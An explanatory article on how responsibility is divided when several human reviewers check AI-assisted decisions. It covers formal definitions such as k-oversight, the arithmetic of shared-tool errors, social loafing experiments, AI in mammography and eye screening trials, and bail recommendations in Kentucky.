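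*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes this as the most influential formal account to combine causation with knowledge, but disputes its use of game theory in place of causal models. Halpern makes a related complaint that nobody has defined "sufficient" in the NESS test. In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning and drinking the tea still look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire a cause of it. One can add the condition that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect, but then one might also have to add that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where to stop. Similarly, the causes of the discharge in the head-scan case were sufficient only because no hospital rule required patients on blood thinners to stay overnight.

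### Oversight by at least k people

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, August 2026) is less about dividing responsibility after a harm than about designing procedures in which enough people could have prevented it. Mohsen and Naumov wrote it with teams of AI agents in mind, but the definitions apply equally to people.

They draw a procedure as a graph. Each point at which someone must choose is a node, with arrows to the possible next nodes. The procedure stops at end nodes, some of them harmful. Each decision node belongs to at most one agent. The main definitions are:

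1. A strategy is a fixed choice for each node that an agent controls.
2. A strategy avoids harm from a node if following it from there keeps the procedure away from every harmful end, whatever the other agents do.
3. An agent is responsible along a path to a harmful end if the agent had a strategy that avoided harm from at least one node on that path.
4. A procedure has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible along every path from a starting node to a harmful end.

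In one example, three factories take turns dumping waste into lakes. Factory 1 must choose Lake A or B, Factory 2 must choose B or C, and Factory 3 must choose A or C. Two loads in the same lake kill its fish. If Factory 1 chooses A and Factory 2 chooses B, Factory 3 can save all the fish by choosing C, and it is responsible if it chooses A. But if Factory 1 chooses A and Factory 2 chooses C, Factory 3 will kill fish whatever it does. Nobody is responsible in that case, because no factory could have guaranteed at any point that the fish would survive.

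This responsibility gap closes if one company controls Factories 2 and 3, because it can coordinate them to suit whatever Factory 1 does. The procedure then has 1-oversight. No division of control over the three factories gives 2-oversight.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that a procedure with k-oversight under some division of control can also have it with only k agents. In the proof, they give every node a rank, with 0 for harmful ends and infinity for harmless ones. No step may lower the rank by more than one, and every decision node must have at least one step that does not lower it. If the starting node has rank k or more, any path to harm must therefore pass through every rank from k down to 1.

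The construction then gives all rank 1 nodes to the first agent, all rank 2 nodes to the second, and so on. Each agent can block every path to harm by refusing to lower the rank at its own nodes, so all k agents are responsible whenever harm occurs. An algorithm can find the highest possible ranks, and so the greatest achievable k, in a time that stays manageable as the graph grows.

Closing every responsibility gap may have a drawback, though. Braham and van Hees show in *Voids or Fragmentation* that, in a large class of situations, a procedure without a dictator can rule out gaps only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome.

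### Three reviewers and one bleed

The following example applies the definitions of Chockler and Halpern and of Mohsen and Naumov to a review procedure. Neither pair discusses this example. Dina, Emil and Farah read, in that order, a head scan that shows a bleed. Each can object to the report of no bleeding or let it pass. The harm is that the bleed goes unreported.

Suppose first that one objection stops the report and all three reviewers let it pass. Any of them could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1. Each also had a strategy that avoided harm, which was to object. Since the report goes out only if all three pass it, the procedure has 3-oversight.

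Now suppose that two objections are needed to stop the report, and all three reviewers again let it pass. A reviewer's objection would have been decisive only if one colleague had also objected, so k is 1 and each reviewer's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

Under Mohsen and Naumov's definition, by contrast, nobody is responsible, because none of the reviewers had a strategy at any point that guaranteed avoiding harm. Dina could not have guaranteed that the bleed was reported, because Emil and Farah might both have passed the report after she objected. After Dina passed it, Emil would have needed Farah's help. By Farah's turn, her objection alone would not have been enough.

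| Objections needed | Who objects | Degree of responsibility (Dina, Emil, Farah) | Responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | All three |
| Two | Nobody | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | Nobody |
| Two | Dina only | 0, 1, 1 | Emil and Farah |
| Two | Emil only | 1, 0, 1 | Farah |
| Two | Farah only | 1, 1, 0 | Nobody |

The measures disagree most in the last row. Dina and Emil each have the highest possible degree, because Farah objected and either of them could have supplied the second objection. But when they decided, they could not count on Farah to object. Chockler and Halpern look for the fewest changes to what the others actually did, while Mohsen and Naumov require a guarantee that holds whatever the others do.

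It seems odd that three people can let a visible bleed through without any of them being responsible. Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge the problem in a similar case, where three people vote simultaneously to kill a cat. They say most people would hold all three responsible. All three would also be responsible under an account based on whether each voter made the best effort to save the cat, but Mohsen and Naumov think that account applies only when everyone acts once and at the same time.

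Under Braham and van Hees's test, all three reviewers would also be responsible, provided objecting was reasonable and each could expect a colleague to pass the report. A reviewer who objects is never a cause of the miss. The test runs into problems when people act in turn and someone's plan depends on what an earlier person does, so it fits best if Dina, Emil and Farah each read the scan independently.

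Another definition that Mohsen and Naumov discuss would hold only Emil responsible. It says that an agent is responsible for "seeing to" a harm if they remove the last chance of avoiding it. Before Emil passed the report, he and Farah could have prevented the harm together, and afterwards nobody could. This seems hard on Emil, who did exactly what Dina had done a moment earlier.

The order of events can also change the degrees of responsibility. Chockler and Halpern give an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both are causes if the model records only who threw, but Billy is not a cause if it also records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, a model that records when the reviewers settled the result would give Farah a degree of 0, because Dina and Emil had already settled it.

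Mohsen and Naumov's theorem suggests a way to close the gap without changing the two-objection rule. Two people can provide 2-oversight if Dina makes the first decision, and also the second if she objected in the first, while Emil makes all the others. Dina can then stop the report by objecting twice, and Emil can stop it by objecting every time he decides. No division of control gives 3-oversight under this rule. The solution is mathematically correct, but a hospital that requires two objections presumably wants them from two people, and this arrangement lets one person make both.

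### False alarms

If a missed bleed is the only harmful outcome in the graph, a reviewer who objects to every scan has a perfect strategy, and her degree of responsibility for missed bleeds is always 0. But she would keep healthy people in the hospital and make her colleagues reread scans unnecessarily. In the bail case, a supervisor who overrode every recommendation to detain would never be responsible for a needless detention, no matter how many released defendants failed to appear.

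*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) notes that Chockler and Halpern's measures do not account for how good or bad the possible outcomes are, what else a person could have done, or what the person intended. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and alternatives, and said that moral questions would require both.

If an analyst adds false alarms to Mohsen and Naumov's graph as a second kind of harmful end, the one-objection rule looks much worse. Suppose Dina objects to a scan with no bleed. She could not have guaranteed a harmless result by passing the report, because Emil or Farah might still have raised a false alarm. Emil and Farah could not have stopped her. By this measure, nobody is responsible for the false alarm, even though Dina raised it. A procedure with 3-oversight for missed bleeds can therefore have none for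 false alarms. Chockler and Halpern's measure handles this better, since Dina has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the others would have passed the report.

Even with false alarms included, the graph assumes that reviewers can tell a scan with a bleed from one without. Dina's strategy can be to object at nodes with a bleed and pass at nodes without one, but she cannot follow it if the bleed is too thin to see. Braham and van Hees similarly assume that people know everything relevant except what the others will do. Of these measures, only Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame accounts for a reviewer who could not tell whether there was a bleed.

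### Unequal authority

Dina, Emil and Farah have equal votes, but few real reviewers do. Halpern considers two voters who support the same candidate, one with 8 votes and the other with 3. If neither can split their votes, the voter with 8 has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other has 0. If both can split their votes, the degree of the voter with 3 rises to 1/2, and it would still be 1/2 if that voter had 1 vote and the other had 1,000. Assigning weights to the voters can correct this, but someone has to choose the weights.

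In hospitals and courts, the difference is often between advising and deciding. If the harm is the discharge of the man who fell, and the emergency physician would have kept him had the report mentioned blood, she and the remote radiologist each have a degree of 1. But only the physician is responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense, because she could have guaranteed that he stayed. The radiologist could only have given her a reason to keep him, and in the graph the physician can ignore that reason.

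Under this definition, the physician who relied on the report is responsible, but the radiologist who wrote it is not. The first judge in the bail case is also responsible, while the pretrial officer and the supervisor are not, because neither of them could guarantee the defendant's release. A hospital or court that used this definition to assign blame could easily turn whoever decides last into a moral crumple zone.

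### The influence of the tool

The calculations so far leave out the AI tool, and a factor missing from a model cannot be a cause in it. Halpern points out that a model of lung cancer with no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused the disease.

Suppose Dina, Emil and Farah all passed the report because the tool did not flag the scan, and all three would have objected if it had. If stopping the report takes two objections, each reviewer still has a degree of 1/2, but the missing flag has a degree of 1, since a flag alone would have changed all three decisions. Attention would then turn to the people who built the tool or set its threshold.

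Adding the tool to Mohsen and Naumov's graph makes less difference. Under the one-objection rule, each reviewer can still object when the tool raises no flag, and that option counts equally under the definition whether the reviewer examines every image or has followed the tool on the last thousand scans. A procedure can therefore meet the definition of 3-oversight even if all three reviewers miss whatever the tool misses.

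## How many errors several reviewers catch when they share one AI tool

If any one of three reviewers can stop a mistaken report, it gets through only when all three miss the mistake. How often that happens depends on how much their errors overlap, and relying on the same AI tool can increase that overlap.

### The calculation

Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of the bleeds on head scans, and a bleed that one reviewer has missed is no harder for the next to spot than any other bleed. Their errors are then independent, so the first two both miss 4% of the bleeds (20% of 20%), and all three miss 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

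Now suppose all three use a tool that fails to flag 10% of bleeds, and that each reviewer misses 60% of the unflagged ones. If each still misses 20% overall, the miss rate on the flagged bleeds, q, must satisfy

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × q = 0.2

so q is about 0.156. Someone who tested the reviewers one at a time would find them exactly as accurate as before. But the share of bleeds that all three miss is now

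0.1 × 0.6³ + 0.9 × 0.156³ ≈ 0.025

or 2.5%, about three times as many. (This assumes that their errors are still independent within each of the two groups of bleeds.) The tool failed to flag 86% of the bleeds that get past everyone.

| Reviewers | All miss, independent errors | All miss, shared tool | Remaining bleeds the last reviewer catches, shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
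| 2 | 4% | 5.8% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 57% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.3% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 42% |

The last column shows why extra reviewers help so little. The first few catch most of the flagged bleeds, so the bleeds left for later reviewers are increasingly ones the tool missed, which all reviewers are bad at catching. It takes five reviewers with the tool to match three whose errors are independent.

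A good tool should make each reviewer more accurate, so holding the average miss rate at 20% understates its benefit. If no reviewer ever misses a bleed that the tool flags, each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 6%, but the three together still miss 2.2% of bleeds. Every radiologist at a hospital could therefore improve while the number of bleeds that all of them miss goes up.

The result depends heavily on the assumed miss rates. If each reviewer missed 40% of unflagged bleeds instead of 60%, the three would jointly miss 1.1% of all bleeds, and at 80% they would jointly miss 5.3%. The head-scan tools at Medica and in the veterans' program missed about 14% and 24% of bleeds, more than the 10% assumed here. With those rates and the other assumptions unchanged, three reviewers would jointly miss 3.3% and 5.3%.

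The man who fell had less protection than the table suggests, because only one of his three reviewers read the scan before he went home.

In the bail case, the shared source of error was the database, not the tool. Another reviewer with the same record would probably have added little, but the second judge had different information.

### When sharing a task reduces effort

In the examples so far, a second reviewer has always helped at least a little. But adding one can make the result worse if people work less carefully because someone else is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing. If two reviewers make independent errors and each misses a share p of bleeds, both will miss the same bleed in a share p² of cases. If one reviewer working alone would miss 20%, the pair does worse when p² is above 0.2, which happens when each misses more than about 45%.

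For two reviewers to do worse than one, each would have to become more than twice as careless. In larger groups, smaller losses add up. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, describe a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each new member makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still do better than a single person, but larger ones eventually do worse. If reviewers would each miss 20% of errors alone, and each added reviewer raises everyone's miss rate by 15 percentage points, then two reviewers jointly miss 12.3%, three miss 12.5%, four miss 17.9% and five miss 32.8%.

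One explanation for loafing is that people put only as much effort into a shared task as they expect to matter. One diligent person can usually check a reliable machine alone, so a second person may see little point in checking it thoroughly.

### Early experiments on shared monitoring

Researchers studied this in aviation long before hospitals used AI tools. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, and students without it missed 0.18. Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid averaged 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The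 calculation assumes this same pattern, in which the aid improves average performance but makes people worse where it fails.

A second experiment compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone. The pilot flew and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, with no significant difference between crews and individuals on either measure. If someone working alone misses 1.85 of six events, two people with independent errors should jointly miss only about 0.6. However, the arithmetic kept the co-pilots from giving the instruments their full attention.

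Skitka, the aviation psychologist Kathleen Mosier and others published this comparison in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of events they missed. Telling them that they must verify every instruction had no clear effect on either. According to Cymek and colleagues, a 2001 paper on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues again found no obvious advantage for teams.

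None of this shows whether a second person fails to help because both people put in less effort or because both overlook the same things. In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues measured effort directly by counting how often people checked an automated system when they believed they were working alone and when they believed a crewmate was checking it too. People who believed they had a crewmate checked less and ran a higher risk of missing failures. But those working alone checked nearly everything, which left almost no room for a pair to do better.

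Cymek and colleagues made the task hard enough for a fair comparison. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. An automated system gave 144 diagnoses, and participants could check each one against the raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

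People working alone checked an average of 112 diagnoses and left 22% unchecked, while people with a partner checked 85 and left 41% unchecked. These rates are close to the example of reviewers who each miss 20% alone and just under 45% when working together. At least one member of each pair checked 125 diagnoses on average. If partners had each checked as many diagnoses as people working alone, and had skipped diagnoses independently, the number would have been about 137. Adding a second person therefore achieved about half of the possible gain, and the increase from 112 to 125 was not statistically significant.

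With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest real benefit. The automated system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. The trend over time is more worrying for long shifts. People working alone checked slightly more over the session, while those with partners checked slightly less, and most of the pairs' advantage disappeared after about eight minutes. Both groups reported similar motivation.

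A later pair of experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. The loss disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own work. With a 25% drop, a reviewer who catches 80% of bleeds alone would catch 60%. Two such reviewers with independent errors would both miss 16% of bleeds, only slightly fewer than the 20% that one reviewer working alone would miss.

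People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, people searched images for defects, either alone or with a robot teammate. Those working alone found about four in five defects and those with the robot about three in five, according to The Psychologist. The two groups spent similar amounts of time, examined similar shares of the images and strongly agreed that they had tried hard. A hospital might not detect this kind of loafing if it only checks how long its radiologists spend on each scan or asks them how careful they are.

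It is unclear how much of this applies to hospitals. The students had no patients and little experience, and nobody could hold them to a professional standard. Radiologists sign their reports, and the two who read the man's scan worked hours apart. The experiments are good evidence that a second checker can add almost nothing, but they can't reliably show how often this happens on a night shift.

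### When the second reader sees the first reader's marks

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about radiologists. The study used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system each acted as first reader and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed every case with one first reader's boxes on the screen. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own, and their decision was final.

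The researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or a human, and whether the second reader knew the source. All boxes looked the same. With two breasts per woman and four second readers, there were 1,760 double readings, including 368 of breasts with cancer.

| First reader | Cancers found by first reader alone | Cancers found after second reader | Correct all-clears after second reader |
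|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 84.3% | 90.7% | 83.6% |
| AI | 83.6% | 85.2% | 79.5% |

The first readers, human and AI together, missed cancer in 52 of the 368 readings. The second readers missed 32 of those 52 cancers (62%), but only 13 of the 316 that the first readers had marked (4%). The 62% is close to the 60% in the calculation. Both readers missed the cancer in 8.7% of readings, five times the 1.7% expected if their errors were independent.

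If three second readers with these miss rates saw the same first reader's boxes, they would jointly miss about 3.3% of cancers, compared with 0.2% if their errors were independent. The 62% is not very precise, however, because several second readers saw each cancer, so the 52 missed readings involved at most 23 different cancers.

For first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI, mostly because second readers dismissed its false alarms instead of simply following it. Sossavi and colleagues also report that the correction rate rose from 13.6% to 19.1% when second readers knew who had drawn the boxes. Their full table shows second readers correcting 213 of 446 errors, or about 48%, so the reported rates must have a different base.

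Second readers also dismissed correct boxes. The AI had found all 13 cancers that the first reader marked and the second reader rejected, and in six of those cases the second reader did not know that the boxes came from an AI. If the cancers were split evenly between the two groups, as the randomization intended, accepting those 13 boxes would have raised the share found after an AI reading from 85% to about 92%. The lower detection rate in the table therefore seems to come from second readers doubting the AI's marks too much, rather than from trusting it when it marked nothing.

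This may depend on the tool. The AI wrongly marked more than a quarter of the breasts without cancer, and the second readers had seen a summary of its common mistakes, so they had reason to be skeptical. Radiologists might be much more willing to believe a tool like Medica's, whose all-clears were nearly always right.

The second reader's power to overrule the first also matters, because the calculation assumes that one objection is enough. Under that rule, the two readers in this experiment would have missed 8.7% of cancers instead of 12.2%, but raised false alarms for 32% of the breasts without cancer instead of 18%.

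The study has other limits. Well under 1% of women in ordinary screening have cancer, and readers who know that cancers are common in a set of images may look harder. The second readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison, all the cases came from one center, and one author works for the company that makes the AI. Comparisons between the randomized groups are more reliable than the percentages.

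### Cases that are hard for everyone

Two reviewers can also miss the same thing because it is difficult to see. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss program whose cancers were found between screenings. In 82 cases, the radiologists could find no sign of cancer even in retrospect, so additional readers would not have helped these women.

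A tool is likely to miss many of the same difficult cases that people do. If reviewers miss 60% of the bleeds a tool fails to flag, they miss some because the bleeds are thin and others because nobody was looking hard, and only the second group reflects automation bias. Because some bleeds are hard for everyone to see, the 0.8% for three unaided reviewers is too optimistic, and the tool does less harm than a comparison with full independence suggests.

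Eye screening can show the effect of difficulty alone. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) used 6,904 retinal photographs that three specialists had already labeled without seeing the AI's answers or one another's. They calculated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the first two readers. If the AI and the human agreed, their answer stood, and if they disagreed, a second human's label decided.

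This cut the number of human readings by 46% to 49%. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, the share of cases found did not change significantly. For age-related macular degeneration, two of the three combinations of readers found significantly more cases with the AI (91.6% and 95.0%, against 84.5% without it), and the third did about as well as before.

The AI's misses were still hard to correct. For diabetic retinopathy, a majority vote of the three specialists found 97.4% of all cases. But of the 37 cases the AI missed, the procedure caught only 17 to 20, depending on which two specialists took part. For macular degeneration, it caught 2 to 20 of the 67 cases the AI missed. The specialists had not seen the AI's answers, so automation bias cannot explain the remaining misses.

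The decision rule explains part of it. Both humans have to spot the disease to overturn a miss by the AI. If the first agrees with the AI that the eye is healthy, the second never looks at it. Dina, Emil and Farah likewise needed two objections to stop a report, but here one of the three votes comes from the AI.

False alarms are easier to fix because two specialists will usually agree that a healthy eye is healthy. The procedure corrected at least 90% of the false alarms for diabetic retinopathy. Baek and colleagues left out images on which the experts could not reach a definite answer, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Two of the four authors work for the AI's maker.

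### AI in breast-screening trials

The best evidence about AI in double reading comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas, which influenced where the radiologists looked.

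In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists using the AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under double reading. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, notes that this difference was not quite statistically significant and that 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 under double reading, and that radiologists using the AI had 44% less reading work.

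Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. A better test is whether fewer women develop interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial therefore met its goal of showing that the AI workflow was not more than 20% worse, but it did not establish that the workflow was better on this measure.

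Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups. This is strong evidence against reading the calculation to mean that sharing a tool always leads to more joint misses than it prevents. If it did, screening with AI in MASAI should have detected fewer cancers, especially since most women had only one radiologist.

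The trial also shows that it is unrealistic to assume reviewers' errors are independent, even without AI. Ordinary double reading missed 26.2% of cancers. If the two radiologists' errors were independent, each would have to miss 51% of cancers to produce that rate. Many of the missed cancers were probably invisible or had not yet developed at screening.

An AI tool can raise the overall detection rate while making some cancers easier to miss. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and 45.0% of interval cancers in an earlier group of Norwegian mammograms. Under MASAI's rule, only one reader would have examined each of the remaining 12.9% and 55.0%. If a low score also makes that reader less careful, these cancers lose the second reader and get less scrutiny from the first. Checking for this effect would require a separate count of missed cancers among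 low-scoring mammograms, because the overall detection rate doesn't show it.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an independent reader. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case went to a consensus meeting if the AI's score was above a set threshold, even when neither radiologist had found anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than ordinary double reading. Sossavi and colleagues report that pairing the AI with one radiologist halved the independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but sent 38% more cases to arbitration.

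An AI reader cannot cause automation bias in the first readings if its answer is hidden, though it may still miss the same difficult cancers as the human readers. Participants in the consensus meeting do see its flag, and they appear to give it less weight than a radiologist's. If they dismiss a correct flag, they can at least be identified, and they had a chance to recall the woman.

Responsibility is harder to trace in MASAI's design. Suppose a woman's mammogram gets a score of 4, one radiologist clears it and a cancer appears a year later. Under double reading, a second radiologist would have looked too. The program has a good reason to remove that reader, since women in the trial did at least as well overall. But the trial measured cancers, false alarms and workload, which doesn't settle whether the program, the maker of the AI or the radiologist should explain the missed cancer to this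 woman. As the only person who looked at the image, the radiologist could become a moral crumple zone for a miss that a second reader might have caught.

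## How assigned responsibility changes what reviewers do

Hospitals and courts can tell reviewers in advance who will answer for a mistake, hoping that people who expect to take the blame will check more carefully. The early automation experiments gave this mixed support. Telling people to verify everything did little in the 2000 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, but in the 2018 experiments on shared monitoring, expecting individual feedback made up for the reduced checking that came with having a partner. Telling reviewers to check may therefore do less than letting them know that someone will look at their results.

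### Physicians and an AI's developers

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested stated duties on 96 licensed physicians, who each diagnosed ten short written cases online. The cases came from the Chinese medical licensing examination, five of them easy and five difficult. For each case, the physicians went through these steps:

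1. They entered a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7.
2. They saw a diagnosis from ChatGPT, with its reasons.
3. If the two diagnoses matched, they moved on to the next case.
4. If the diagnoses differed, they could revise their own and rate their confidence again.

Liu and Wu randomly assigned physicians to four groups. The control group read nothing about responsibility. The second group read that the physician had full responsibility, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. Physicians in the fourth group, called "dynamic" in the study, saw a reminder about responsibility when they disagreed with ChatGPT.

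| Group (24 physicians each) | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians who saw the reminder got about one and a quarter more cases right out of ten than the control group (p = .004). Those who shared responsibility equally got about one fewer right, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .07). Full responsibility made almost no difference. Liu and Wu made six comparisons, one for each pair of groups, and a common correction for that many would lower the threshold for significance from .05 to about .008. The reminder's advantage over the control group would still be significant, but the difference between full and equal responsibility (p = .047) would not.

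The last column shows calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. Liu and Wu converted confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and took its distance from the accuracy score, so a lower number is better. A physician with an average confidence of 0.8 who gets 60% of cases right has a gap of 0.2. If the gaps come from overconfidence, average confidence was about 0.88 in the equal group, which got half its cases wrong, and about 0.74 in the control group. The difference in calibration between these two groups is statistically significant (p < .001).

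The reminder group's gap of 0.040 is probably the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, in which too much confidence on one case can cancel out too little on another. An average of the gaps on single cases would be that small only if physicians were almost certain of every correct diagnosis and had almost no confidence in every wrong one. The reminder may therefore have brought physicians' overall confidence into line with their overall accuracy without helping them recognize which diagnoses were wrong.

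It is also unclear why the reminder worked. The four groups were about equally accurate before they saw ChatGPT's answers. Afterward, physicians in the equal and reminder groups agreed with ChatGPT more, revised their diagnoses more, found the work less demanding and claimed less of the credit than physicians in the other two groups. Yet the reminder group finished with the best accuracy and the equal group with the worst, so the difference must have come from which diagnoses they changed rather than from a greater willingness to revise. Liu and Wu consider it plausible that equal sharing weakened the physicians' sense of duty, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

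The experiment does not support their further claim that the result for full responsibility contradicts the legal doctrine of the physician as "captain of the ship". Physicians normally expect to answer for their diagnoses, so the control group probably assumed full responsibility without reading a statement about it. The experiment therefore shows only that repeating a familiar duty adds little. It cannot show that legal liability has no effect, because no statement in an online exercise could expose anyone to a lawsuit or a disciplinary hearing.

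The size of the reminder's benefit is uncertain because each group had only 24 people; the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 21 percentage points. The physicians knew which arrangement they were under and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Liu and Wu also acknowledge that physicians might stop noticing the reminder over a night of real cases, even if it helps over ten.

More fundamentally, a reminder that depends on disagreement will not appear when the tool and the reviewer make the same mistake. In the case of the man who fell, the tool and the remote radiologist both missed the bleed, so there would have been no reminder. The physicians in the experiment also had to commit to a diagnosis before they saw ChatGPT's, whereas a radiologist who knows from the start that the tool has not flagged a scan may never form a separate opinion that could conflict with it.

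### Feeling responsible for a crash

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured people's own sense of responsibility, which Liu and Wu did not measure. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI tool grayed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six options and others with four, two or one. The correct action was always available in the first nine videos, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

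People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group, and the groups differed significantly overall (p < .001). They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. Among the groups with two or more actions, the number of actions made no significant difference. Across all groups, the number of actions did not affect how responsible participants thought the developer was. Faas and colleagues report the same for the AI system in their summary, but their detailed results show a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

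Feeling less responsible was not associated with worse decisions in this study. Participants with one option chose faster and more accurately than everyone else because the tool had already removed the wrong answers. If the tool had left only a wrong action, a participant could have avoided the error only by rejecting it, and participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

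No participant could have prevented the final crash, but those with six options felt more responsible for it than those with one, who had a fairly accurate view of their own part. People can apparently put themselves in a moral crumple zone when an interface gives them several options, even if none of the options works. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

These results suggest that the pretrial officer's supervisor, who has two real options, would still feel responsible for the outcome. But the participants were members of the public who did not stand to lose a drone, and Faas and colleagues did not test whether people who felt more responsible checked more carefully.

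### How a recommendation might shield a judge

Judges setting bail have an incentive to err toward jailing defendants, because the public can see when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, argues that a lenient recommendation weakens this incentive by moving some of the blame for a bad release from the judge to whoever wrote the recommendation.

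In Albright's model, the judge chooses between money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail, and release without it. The judge sets money bail if

P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will be rearrested or miss court. P(detention) is the chance that a defendant given money bail will stay in jail. The costs are those the judge expects to bear personally. Judges are immune from suits for damages over such decisions, so Albright treats the costs as harm to the judge's reputation.

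For example, suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released and a 50% chance of detention if the judge sets money bail, and the judge considers a visible mistake three times as bad as a detention. Release then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and money bail has one of 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release takes away a third of the blame, the expected loss from release falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses release, with no new information about the defendant.

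### Bail in Kentucky

A June 2011 Kentucky law made it possible to test this argument. Pretrial officers already telephoned judges about each defendant and could tell them whether the state's tool rated the risk as low, moderate or high. The new law recommended release without money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those rated high risk, and it didn't change how the tool calculated risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

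Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so the new recommendation should have changed little if recommendations only conveyed information. Albright examined about 131,000 initial bail decisions made between March 2011 and June 2013. After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which had been 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend for high-risk defendants.

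Albright also compared defendants just on either side of the cutoff. Defendants with scores of 13 and 14 were nearly alike, but 13 counted as moderate risk and 14 as high, so only those with 13 got the recommendation. Even before the law, being just below the cutoff raised the release rate by 6.5 percentage points, partly because of the "high risk" label above it. Afterwards it raised the rate by 12.7 points. The recommendation therefore seems to have added 6.2 points, compared with a release rate of 16% for defendants with a score of 14.

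There is a complication, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, and some may have ignored it before. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of the earlier cases. Allowing for the rest lowers the effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient decisions of 30% to 40% near the cutoff. (The 50% in McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, matches Albright's uncorrected estimate for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.)

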